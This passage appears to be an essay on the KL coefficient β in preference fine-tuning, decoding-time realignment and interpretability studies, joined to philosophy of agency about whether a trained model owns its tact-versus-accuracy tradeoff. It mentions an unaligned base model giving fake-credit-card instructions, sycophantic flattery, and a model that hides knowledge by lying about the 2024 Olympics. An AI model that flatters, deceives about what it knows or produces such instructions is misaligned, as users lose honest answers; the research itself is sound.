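In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) chose a fixed β by hand when they trained models to write summaries, using 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. But runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the base model, which made the models hard to compare. In other experiments they therefore chose a target divergence, 6 for vivid descriptions and 10 for cheerful ones, and let a program adjust β. The program raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2 percent at a time.

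Developers still use such controllers. The one in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) has a target divergence of 0.03. It multiplies β by 1.5 if the divergence is more than 20 percent above the target and divides β by 1.5 if the divergence is more than 20 percent below. It keeps β between 0.02 and 0.15.

Someone still has to choose the target or the fixed value, usually by trying several and comparing the results. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people gave poor ratings to models trained with a coefficient of 0 or 2, and that the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), the developers looked for a β that preserved the reward for helpfulness and kept the policy's entropy roughly constant.

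One can also read β as the rate at which average reward would rise if the developers slightly loosened a limit on divergence. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states the training problem as maximizing average reward among policies whose divergence from the base is within a limit. The solution is the reward-tilted optimum for whichever β makes the divergence equal to the limit. In the poem example at β = 1, the divergence is 0.30, and allowing 0.31 would add about 0.01 points of reward. At β = 0.5, the divergence is 1.06, and allowing another 0.01 would add only 0.005 points.

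*ARES* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, proves that the best policy's divergence reaches the limit unless the weight on the KL penalty reaches its boundary. In the poem example, that weight falls to zero when the limit is above 2.30, because a policy that is always blunt earns the maximum reward at a divergence of 2.30.

Developers who choose a limit therefore don't choose the exchange rate directly. With a limit of 0.30, β is about 1 if the rewards favour bluntness, but only about 0.5 if they favour flattery. The base model already leans toward flattery, so moving further from the base model gains less reward in the second case.

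### Changing the rate after training

The coefficient β is a number in the training program, not a separate part of the finished policy. Even someone who knew the policy's probabilities exactly couldn't work out β without knowing the scale of the rewards.

Even so, someone who has both the base and the finished model can calculate what a different β would have produced. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the fact that π*/π₀ equals exp(r/β) divided by a constant. Raising this ratio to the power β/β′ turns the exponential into exp(r/β′), so the optimum for the new coefficient β′ is proportional to

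π₀(y)·(π*(y)/π₀(y))^(β/β′).

In the poem example, going from β = 1 to β′ = 2 means taking the square root of each ratio, multiplying by the base probability and rescaling so the results sum to 1. The flattering, mixed and blunt replies then have probabilities 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, the same as after training at β = 2.

Rescaling over whole replies is impractical for real text, so Liu and colleagues approximate it by applying the formula to one token at a time. When β is changed from 1 to 0.5 this way, the poem model opens with "Frankly" 71 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent at the exact optimum. The method also doubles the time and memory needed to write a reply, because both models have to run. In one demonstration, a user asked how to make a fake credit card. With the exponent at 0, which gives the base model, the reply was a set of instructions. At 1 it was a warning, and at 10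 it was a warning that had begun to lose coherence.

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) put both policies into one network by adding a trainable copy of the bottom layer and leaving the original layers unchanged. Each prompt passes through both the original bottom layer and the copy, the remaining layers process both results, and an adjustable setting controls how the two final predictions are mixed. In one model, changing this setting shifts the reasoning smoothly between long and short. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) proposes letting users choose such a setting, because people interpret values like helpfulness differently.

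A dial like this makes the designer's role look less special. A user who turns it toward frankness for one conversation sets the rate for that conversation without changing the network's parameters.

### The base has a weight too

β is not the only number that developers could set. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, study policies of the form

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α·exp(r(y)/β),

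where the symbol ∝ means that one rescales the results to sum to one. (They use β for the inverse of the coefficient here.) The exponent α is the weight of the base. Ordinary KL-regularized training leaves it at 1, so it doesn't appear in the usual formula. Training with any other α is equivalent to adding β·(α − 1)·log π₀(y) to the reward. For the poem at β = 1, the policies are as follows.

| α | Flattering | Mixed | Blunt |
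|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

At α = 0, the base does not affect the odds between replies. A negative α favours replies that the base rarely gives, and a very large positive α leaves only the base's most likely reply.

In ordinary training, lowering β makes closeness to the base count for less and also makes the policy less random. Adjusting α as well as β can separate these effects. One unit of base log-probability is then worth αβ points of reward instead of β. Setting α to 2 and β to 0.5 leaves this exchange rate at 1 but makes the policy less random, with probabilities of 0.23, 0.42 and 0.35. A developer who lowers only β to get more consistent replies also changes the exchange rate, perhaps without intending to.

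Wang and colleagues calibrate the weights by adjusting them until the combined policy does well on a small set of questions with known answers. They also derive the best weights for a simple case with two possible answers, where the models' log-odds for the correct answer are normally distributed across questions. If the models err independently, each model's weight should be proportional to its average log-odds divided by the variance of those log-odds, which gives more reliable models more weight. By this standard, setting the base's weight to 1 is a choice, just as setting β is.

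### Three different tradeoffs

β controls the tradeoff between reward and closeness to the base, not the tradeoff between values such as tact and accuracy, which is part of the reward itself. Suppose raters give the three replies accuracy scores of 0, 2 and 4 and tact scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the reward is accuracy plus some weight times tact. With a weight of 1, the rewards are 2, 3 and 4, which have the same effect as the usual 0, 1 and 2. With a weight of 3, they are 6, 5 and 4, so the flattering reply earns the most. With a weight of 2, all three replies earn 4. The optimum is then the base distribution whatever β is, so changing β can't substitute for changing the weight on tact.

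Developers can try to set the balance between values deliberately. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values the company intends its Claude models to have, and is used in training them. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic places honesty well above tact by asking Claude not to tell even the white lies that many people consider acceptable, such as claiming to love an unwelcome gift.

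But a reward can also contain a rate that nobody chose. Ziegler and colleagues told raters to penalize inaccurate summaries but said nothing about copying. The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which kept the summaries accurate. For news articles, people preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84 percent of the time. The researchers suspected that some raters had checked mainly for copying because it was quick. If so, the raters' shortcut helped set how much originality the models gave up for accuracy.

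There may also be a tradeoff within a particular reply. One poet mentions that he is about to pay a printer for 500 copies, and another that he wrote the poem for his mother's funeral. A thoughtful critic would be franker with the first, though the critic's general values are the same. If a language model does this, the balance depends on the prompt, since β is the same for both poets.

Closeness to the base model is not always clearly separate from the values in the reward. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of each passage and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty therefore helped define the task, and β partly set how much coherence the model should give up for style.

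### Tact and accuracy in trained models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured how the balance between tact and accuracy changes during training. They borrowed a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues had developed to explain people's choices. In this model, a speaker gives each possible remark a score that combines three goals, each with its own weight:

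- **Informational:** the listener should be able to work out the speaker's real opinion.
- **Social:** the remark should make the listener feel good.
- **Presentational:** the speaker should appear to strike a certain balance between being informative and being kind.

The probability of a remark is proportional to an exponential of its total score. A separate number between 0 and 1 describes the balance the speaker wants to project, with 1 for purely informative and 0 for purely kind.

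In each test, someone who has made something, such as a cake or a poem, asks a speaker for an opinion. The language model is given the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and chooses among eight remarks: four descriptive words and their negations. People who want to be both informative and kind about a bad cake tend to choose indirect remarks such as "not amazing". The researchers inferred the weights that best explained each model's choices.

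They followed eight training runs, which combined two starting models (versions of Qwen and Llama), two sets of human or synthetic feedback, and two training methods (direct preference optimization and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Feedback that emphasized harmlessness led to a higher social weight than feedback that emphasized truthfulness and following instructions. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. Qwen kept a higher informational weight than Llama throughout, and training on the same feedback didn't make the two converge.

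This is some evidence that the balance between tact and accuracy depends heavily on what a model was like before this training. It is less informative about β, because the researchers used only one coefficient for each method, 0.1 for direct preference optimization and 0.001 for PPO. The PPO penalty was so weak that the starting model's influence in those runs may be due more to short training than to the penalty. The starting models had also already been trained to follow instructions, so their differences don't come from pretraining alone.

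The fitted weights describe choices, and the fit assumes that there are three goals. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might describe language models better. So a good fit doesn't show that a model contains three corresponding states, any more than the reward-tilted formula shows that it contains two.

### The argument that the tradeoff belongs to the designer

One might argue that a tradeoff belongs to whoever decides how much of one thing to give up for another. The developers decided this when they chose β, or when they chose a target and had a program calculate β from it. The model had no part in that decision and can't change it. On this view, the model only carries out the developers' tradeoff, as a shop assistant applies discounts set by head office.

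The argument works best for the tradeoff between reward and closeness to the base. Developers penalize divergence because they don't fully trust the reward model and want to keep the text fluent, but the finished model need not share these reasons. If someone asks why it praised an image in the poem, it might answer that the image is good or that the poet seemed upset. It would be strange to answer that moving further from π₀ would have incurred too large a penalty, unless the model cared about its distance from π₀. Similarly, no matter who wrote the table, a shop assistant who cares about neither loyal customers nor the shop's income isn't trading one for the other.

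The argument is much weaker for tact and accuracy. A model could care about both, and the rate at which it trades one for the other may come from raters' habits or the starting model rather than a designer's decision. Even where a company did decide, as Anthropic did about white lies, the argument still needs the premise that a rate set by someone else can't be one's own. Philosophers have tested that premise on people.

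### Frankfurt on identifying with a desire

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked what makes a desire a person's own. His best-known example is an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. The second desire is higher-order because it is about another desire. When the addict takes the drug, he acts on his strongest desire, but not on the one he wants to move him. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it. As Greenspan explains, Frankfurt calls someone who follows desires without reflecting on them a "wanton".

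On Frankfurt's view, a desire's history doesn't determine whether it is the agent's own. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, quote his claim that how freely someone acts doesn't depend on the origin of the conditions that led to the choice. So a rate set by a designer could still be the model's own if the model identified with it. A model with no attitude toward its rate would be like a wanton, and the tradeoff would be its own only in a thin sense.

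But training may have shaped the higher-order attitude too. A model that learned from Anthropic's document might put honesty before tact, and approve of doing so, because of the same training. Its approval would then be poor evidence that the priority is right. On Frankfurt's view, the approval could still make the priority the model's own, just as a woman raised to value honesty can make that value her own by endorsing it as an adult.

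Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, agrees that origin doesn't matter but puts less weight on approval. He imagines a neuroscientist who stimulates a man's brain so that he briefly hates certain people. We learn nothing interesting about the man from this, since anyone would react the same way. But if the neuroscientist permanently changes him so that he gets angry whenever things go well for those people, he has become a worse person, even if he rejects the feeling. Scanlon concludes that an attitude's content matters, not its origin or whether the man can control it.

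By this standard, fine-tuning is like the lasting change, and turning a dial for a single reply is more like the brief stimulation. But Scanlon's conclusion applies only to attitudes, and he thinks a desire usually involves something seeming to be a reason. The resulting balance can therefore be the model's own, whoever trained it, if the poet's feelings seem to the model to be a reason for gentleness, but not if the praise is only a leftover habit, because a habit of that kind involves no attitude.

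### Designed agents and manipulated agents

Other philosophers think that a history of manipulation matters. De Marco and Cyr survey examples set in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, a goddess creates a fertilized egg in a woman, knowing that the child, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. In Derk Pereboom's best-known case, neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason selfishly, and he decides to kill a woman. Many people judge that neither Ernie nor Plum is responsible. Proponents of these arguments add that ordinary people in a deterministic universe don't differ from them in any relevant way, and so aren't responsible either.

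Mele also describes Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of a killer named Chuck. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, finds that this fits her values, and does it. When Chuck was younger, he enjoyed cruelty but not wholeheartedly, and he freely set out to change that. Many people therefore blame Chuck but not Sally, although their values are now similar.

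Fine-tuning resembles different cases depending on what the base model was. If it already had values of its own, reward training changed them as the psychologists changed Sally's. If it could only predict text, there was no earlier agent to override, and the developers were more like Diana. Someone who adjusts a dial during every reply is closest to Plum's neuroscientists. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that such direct control undermines intentional action itself, which gives a reason to treat Plum differently from Ernie.

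These examples concern moral responsibility, which requires more than owning a tradeoff. De Marco and Cyr report John Martin Fischer's suggestion that our intuitions about manipulated people concern their autonomy, which he thinks responsibility doesn't require. They also report Michael McKenna's view that someone like Sally is responsible for what she does afterwards but not for having the character she acts from. Similarly, it seems that a model might own the compromise it makes in a reply without being responsible for having the rate that produced it.

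Developers also foresee less than Diana does. Todd, in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, asks why Diana isn't worried that Ernie will use his free will to do something else, and takes her calm as a sign that he isn't free to. Developers do worry about what their models will do, and test them for that reason. This doesn't show that the models are free, because people also worry about things that are merely unpredictable, such as a roll of the dice.

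### Genes and upbringing set human rates too

Nobody chooses the temperament they are born with or the family that first teaches them when to be tactful. If a rate set from outside can't be one's own, then hardly any human tradeoff belongs to the person who makes it. Pereboom accepts a parallel conclusion about responsibility. In his third case, Plum grows up in a society that teaches him to be selfish, and in his fourth, Plum becomes selfish in the ordinary way in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that Plum is no more responsible in these cases than when neuroscientists manipulate him. McKenna argues in the opposite direction, starting from the ordinary case, where an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible, and then taking the same open-minded view of the manipulated case.

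Two examples suggest that responsibility doesn't depend on whether someone intended the result, even if that is a difference between developers and parents or genes. *Zygote Argument Remixed* replaces Diana with ordinary parents who conceive Ernie intending that he perform the act thirty years later, and argues that their intention makes no difference to whether he is responsible as an adult. In an example from De Marco and Cyr's survey, Natalie undergoes the same change as Sally, but a freak electromagnetic storm causes it. Anyone who excuses Natalie can't be doing so because somebody intended the change.

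The intuitions may not be very secure. Cova reports in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that ordinary people's judgements about zygote cases don't support the zygote argument. Mickelson argues that Ernie lacks free will because he didn't create himself in the way freedom requires. Nobody else has either, so this explanation applies equally to agents without designers.

A designer's intentions can still matter when we judge the designer. Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that if AI systems came to matter morally, shaping them to want to serve us would impair their autonomy. Parents who raised a child to want only to serve them would wrong the child, even though the grown child's wish to serve would be real.

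### Noticing and revising the rate

Origin alone is therefore a poor test of ownership. A more promising difference is that people can often notice how they weigh things and change it. Scanlon gives the example of a husband whose wife's feelings don't spontaneously occur to him when he makes plans. Because he knows this about himself, he stops before committing to anything and considers what she would want. This changes how much her feelings count in what he does, even though his first reaction stays the same.

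A language model could do something similar without changing its parameters or β. While drafting a reply, it might notice that it has praised a weak poem too warmly and rewrite the opening. A bias that shows up only across conversations would be harder for it to notice without a record of them.

Murthy and colleagues told models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. The inferred weights moved in the expected directions, and further than people's do under similar instructions. This is some evidence that a finished model's balance between tact and accuracy can change from one conversation to the next. Without such instructions, models that reasoned before answering projected a more informative balance, by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that difference may come from how companies train reasoning models, because the comparison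 was between different models.

Following an instruction is different from revising the rate of a tradeoff. When the prompt told models to make people feel good, a small amount of reasoning pushed them further toward what the researchers regard as sycophancy. The reasoning strengthened the goal in the prompt, whereas an agent revising its own priorities might have questioned that goal.

A tradeoff can also be a person's own even if she isn't free to adopt whatever rate she likes. Scanlon points out that when Martin Luther said he could not do otherwise, he was emphasizing how fully the action was his, because it reflected what he took to be compelling reasons. An honest woman may be unable to bring herself to flatter a friend, but her honesty is still her own. This seems to depend on whether her priorities respond to reasons. If she learned that her bluntness had driven several young poets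 to give up writing, she would at least reconsider.

A capacity to reconsider a tradeoff makes a difference to whose tradeoff it is, even if training produced that capacity, just as people owe theirs to genes and upbringing. It lets the model's balance between tact and accuracy depend on what else the model believes and cares about, as well as on its training. If the poem model learned that its gentle reviews had led poets to spend their savings on printing, and became franker because of that, the new balance would be its own in a way that the number in the training program was not.

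## Do trained networks keep the two factors apart?

The formula for π* doesn't specify how a network computes its frequencies. A network could match the poem policy by adding separate estimates of how people usually write and what raters liked, or it could compute 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 directly from the poem. The frozen copy of the base model normally isn't used after training, so any separation would have to be inside the trained network.

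In an example from Marks and colleagues, developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might simulate a character who knows the results and lies about them. Or it might usually simulate a well-informed character, and switch to one whose knowledge stops at 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. The answers are the same in both cases, but the mechanism determines whether the character giving them is hiding something it knows.

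### What would count as two motivations?

To find two motivations in a network, one from the base and one from reward training, researchers would first need to identify two components that they could change separately. Both would have to be active in the same choice and favour different replies, and removing either would have to move the choice toward the reply the other favours. These conditions apply the earlier tests of separate states and separate variation to a network. Components that met them might still be a habit and a desire, so calling both motivations would take further evidence, such as a remainder.

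Finding components that combine by multiplication is not enough, because language models are full of them. In a transformer, the usual kind of language model, each layer adds vectors (lists of numbers) to a running total, and the model reads its prediction off the final total. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, describe what happens when a layer adds a vector v with strength m to a total x. If one reads the prediction off at that point, the probability of token w is

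p(w) ∝ exp(e_w·x)·exp(e_w·m·v),

where e_w is the vector the model associates with that token. Each addition therefore acts like one more expert in a product. GPT2-medium, the small model they studied, has 24 layers with 4,096 such vectors in each, or about 98,000 in all, and nobody would credit it with 98,000 motivations. The two components would have to match the preferences of the base and the reward across many prompts.

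Being able to remove a part doesn't show that a network keeps the two factors apart either. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to save memory, leaves the base model's parameters unchanged and stores what training adds in small extra matrices. Deleting those matrices restores the base model exactly, but deleting the base parameters doesn't leave a model that chooses replies by reward, because the matrices can't generate text on their own.

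### An agent with two networks

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built an agent that does keep two parts. They wanted to explain why people seem to act sometimes from habit and sometimes after deliberation. Their agent has a default network and a control network, which are the same size and receive the same inputs. The control network learns to earn reward, with a KL penalty for departing from the default network's policy. The default network learns to imitate the control network, but noise in its parameters limits it to simple rules. Together they maximize

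E[R] − λ·[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)],

where R is the reward, L(π₀) measures the complexity of the default policy, and L(π|π₀) is the KL divergence of the control policy from the default. (In practice the two costs have separate weights.) Unlike the frozen base in fine-tuning, this default keeps changing as the agent learns.

In one simulation, the agent had to find a goal in a grid of four rooms. The goal was at the top left in 90 percent of episodes and at the bottom right in the rest, and a cue indicated which. After 30,000 episodes, the agent followed the cue. When the researchers removed the control network and let the default network choose, the agent went to the frequent goal regardless of the cue. Moskovitz and colleagues compare this to patients with damage to the front of the brain, who often end up at a familiar place when they set out for a new one.

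They also trained the agent on the Stroop task, with four times as many word-reading trials as colour-naming ones. The default network's response came to depend only on the word, not on the ink colour or the instruction about which to name. The two policies diverged most when the instruction was to name the ink colour and the word named a different colour.

The researchers measured the agent's reaction time by presenting each stimulus up to five times, until the entropy of the control policy fell below 0.5. With two possible responses, that happens when one has a probability above about 80 percent. Reaction times closely followed the divergence, and both were highest on the conflicting colour-naming trials. A slow response in this model is closer to wavering than the poem model's variety is, because the control policy still gives both responses substantial probability for a single stimulus.

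The penalty also affected which tasks the agent chose. Offered one set of colour-naming trials that was 90 percent conflicting and another that was 10 percent conflicting, it preferred the easier set, as people do. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to the KL term, which imposes a larger penalty on conflicting trials during training. If a language model had learned something similar, it might steer a conversation away from poems that called for frankness. That would be better evidence of a motivation to stay near the base model than flattery would be, however often it occurred.

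Removing the default network instead affected learning. In another simulation, the agent learned to press a lever for reward, and then pressing stopped affecting the reward. The longer the agent had trained beforehand, the longer it kept pressing. After long training, the default network also favoured pressing, and the penalty kept the control network close to it. Without the default network, the agent stopped sooner.

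When the agent chooses an action, however, the default network contributes nothing. In the code, the control network's policy overwrites the default's, so deleting the default network from a finished agent would not change its next action. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their two systems don't compete directly and that the control policy always determines the action. They add that one can equally describe the control network as adjusting the default's probabilities by addition or multiplication. Under that description, every action would depend on the default, but the control network they built produces a complete policy by itself.

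Even with a KL penalty and two real networks, the two parts don't both determine the same choice. The researchers supplied the two networks in advance, and training produced the division of labour between them. That division is impressive given that the networks had the same inputs, but a single network might not divide itself in the same way.

### What happens to the base model's tendencies?

Lee and colleagues examined the internals of GPT2-medium before and after direct preference optimization, in which comparison with a frozen reference model acts as a KL penalty. They first trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's internal activity, and it was 94 percent accurate. They then searched the network for vectors similar in direction to the classifier's and found several that made insults and obscenities more likely. Subtracting one of these while the model generated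 text lowered its average toxicity score from 0.45 to 0.31. The base model therefore had identifiable components that favoured toxic text.

Next they trained the model on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations, which lowered the score to 0.21. The toxic vectors hardly changed. Instead, small changes throughout the network altered its internal activity so that it triggered those vectors less. After the word "Holy", for example, the base model's most likely next word was an obscenity. After training it was "cow", and the obscenity had dropped to fourth place. Lee and colleagues could make the model toxic again by reactivating the vectors.

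The drop in the toxic components' activity indicates that the trained model avoids activating them more than it counteracts them. If they were still pushing toward swearing as hard as before, and something else were pushing back, their activity would not have fallen. The network can still swear, but in most replies that tendency has little influence to oppose. This is one trait in one small model, but it is direct evidence about training tied to a reference model, and it favours a redirected mechanism over two opposed drives.

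Other traits may work differently. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared models before and after post-training, which is any training that follows pretraining. The direction in the network's activity that represents truthfulness was nearly the same in both, and researchers could use either model's direction to influence the other. The direction for refusing requests differed between the two. Marks and colleagues also cite a study in which fewer than 1 percent of the features examined were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often concern refusals or false statements by users. Post-training therefore adds some new components. To show a conflict, researchers would have to find an old component that favours complying as well as a new one for refusing, and show that the old one is still active when the model refuses.

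The two factors may not conflict at many token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared next-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The two distributions were almost identical at more than 80 percent of token positions, and in some cases more than 98 percent. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, changed far more positions. Reinforcement learning made few large changes, but with one loosely constrained method, they sometimes overturned predictions the base model had been confident about.

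Researchers could use such a comparison to find the tokens where a conflict is most likely, much as Moskovitz and colleagues found the hardest Stroop trials. But they would have to run a separate copy of the base model, and a large difference at a token doesn't mean the trained network still favours the old choice there. The closeness isn't evidence of a KL penalty, since most positions stayed the same even in training without one.

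### A direction for good and bad

Perhaps the reward leaves a separate component even if the base doesn't. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small set of neurons encodes how much reward a model can expect from its current position, and that another set encodes errors in that expectation. The expected reward is close to the quantity V in the token-by-token formula, which depends on how well the possible continuations would score. But expecting success is different from wanting it, since a spectator can judge which team is likely to win without caring about the result.

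In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) studied what reward training changes when existing associations are kept to a minimum. They trained language models to move through a maze made of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning, such as a ruler and a card index. One kind of tile gave a large reward, another gave a penalty, and ordinary path tiles gave a very small penalty. They then compared the network's activity before moves onto rewarded tiles with its activity before moves onto punished ones. This gave them one vector for reward and one for punishment, which they tested on tasks unrelated to mazes.

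Adding the punishment vector to a model's activity made the model describe itself more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more requests and backtrack excessively in its reasoning. The vector also resembled the model's representations of negative emotions and made words for failure and impossibility more likely. The reward vector had the opposite effects, and the two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. Han and colleagues call the line between them a functional welfare axis, meaning a representation of how well things are going for the system's goals, but they don't claim that the model feels anything.

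The vectors had these effects even in models that had never been trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that training uses an axis that already exists. Maze training connected the axis to particular tiles, since the axis did not track the maze's goals in models without that training. The results held when the researchers swapped which tiles earned reward, and when they changed the model family, its size and the training algorithm. They also held for both LoRA and full-parameter training, so keeping the base parameters physically separate made little difference.

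A replication, davidafrica's *functional-wellbeing*, suggests that the connection forms as a model learns the task. It compared the directions of the two vectors in the later layers, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the value went from 0.15 early in training to −0.86 after the model mastered the maze. It was 0.09 in a model from another family that never mastered the maze, though a single failed run is weak evidence about that family.

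These results support a shared mechanism, because the reward attached a new object to a scale the base model already had. If the reward had created a separate drive, researchers might expect to find a new component that the base model lacked. Reward and punishment are also opposite ends of the existing scale, so a model drawn to one tile and repelled by another need not have two drives.

The study doesn't show how a KL penalty would change these effects. Neither its abstract nor the replication's description mentions one, and the effects largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, so they don't seem to depend on such a penalty. The emoji were also neutral by design, so the base model had few preferences that could conflict with the reward. An experiment closer to the poem example would reward a tile that the base model tended to avoid.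 Researchers could then look for the original avoidance in the trained network and test whether removing it made the model go to the tile more readily.

### The Assistant axis

Research on the characters that language models simulate shows a similar pattern. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three chat models to play 275 roles, from lawyers to ghosts, and recorded each network's average activity in each role. The main dimension along which the roles differed was almost the same in all three models, with fantastical characters such as bards at one end and consultants, reviewers and the model's ordinary Assistant character at the other. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant axis as the difference between the Assistant's average activity and the average for the fully played roles.

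Moving a model along this axis changed who it claimed to be. The researchers told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from. It normally answered that a laboratory in China had developed it, but when they steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

To find out whether post-training had created the axis, Lu and colleagues extracted it from two chat models and used it to steer the corresponding base models. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant made the completions describe therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. The researchers conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training later adds associations such as being an AI.

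They also write that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. Their results fit a model that takes on a character to suit the conversation better than they fit one under a steady pull from its base, which the word "tethers" may suggest. In simulated conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, the models drifted away from the Assistant, while in conversations about coding they stayed close to it. The user's latest message predicted a model's position on the axis well, but hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

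A position on one axis is a single number, so moving away from the Assistant doesn't require a second, stronger drive. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but a model that had played the demon gave more harmful replies. Something besides the axis therefore determines which character replaces the Assistant. The axis and this other factor may be separable influences on the same reply, but they don't correspond to base and reward, because the base model already has both the axis and the characters.

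The experiments support a shared mechanism for the Assistant and the other roles. They provide little evidence about the KL penalty, because Lu and colleagues examined finished models and didn't compare training with and without it.

### Denying that 3 + 5 = 8

Some replies look much more like a conflict. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. In its reasoning before the reply, the model checked the sum and concluded that the equation was correct. It then began its reply with "No" and called the equation incorrect. It reversed itself in the next line, apologized for the confusion, and ended by affirming that the equation was true.

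Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the opening came from a strong bias toward answering "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. They think the network was trying to portray a single character, the Assistant, but had contradictory beliefs about it. It expected the Assistant to say "No" to such questions, perhaps because they are often trick questions, but also to be knowledgeable and helpful.

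A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve the character, is that training may have left the network with one tendency to begin such answers with "No" and another to give the result of the arithmetic. Because the model writes one token at a time, the first tendency could determine the opening word and the second most of what follows. The correct answer was already in the model's reasoning when it wrote "No", so both tendencies may have been active at that point.

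If the "No" comes from a belief that the question is a trick, telling the model that the question is from a young child's homework should make the "No" less likely. That information should have less effect if the "No" comes from a fixed tendency to begin with that word.

The correction and the apology also resemble a remainder, because the answer the model didn't give in its first word still shaped the rest of the reply. But people who notice a slip in their own writing often correct it and apologize, so a model that had learned how such passages continue would do the same. The "No" is also a poor candidate for a motivation, since it is more like a habitual error in the Stroop task.

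So the reply is evidence of two competing influences, but not yet of two drives. It also doesn't show that one influence came from the base model and the other from reward. The bias toward "No" could come from trick questions in the pretraining text, or from later training that rewarded the model for correcting false statements. Marks and colleagues don't connect the case to a KL penalty.

Researchers could settle part of this by looking for the components responsible. Suppose disabling one component made the reply begin with "Yes", while the model still rejected 3 + 5 = 9, and disabling another kept the "No" but removed the correction. If both components were active when the model produced its first word, the network would contain two separable influences on a single answer. Running the same tests on the base model would show which of them existed before post-training.
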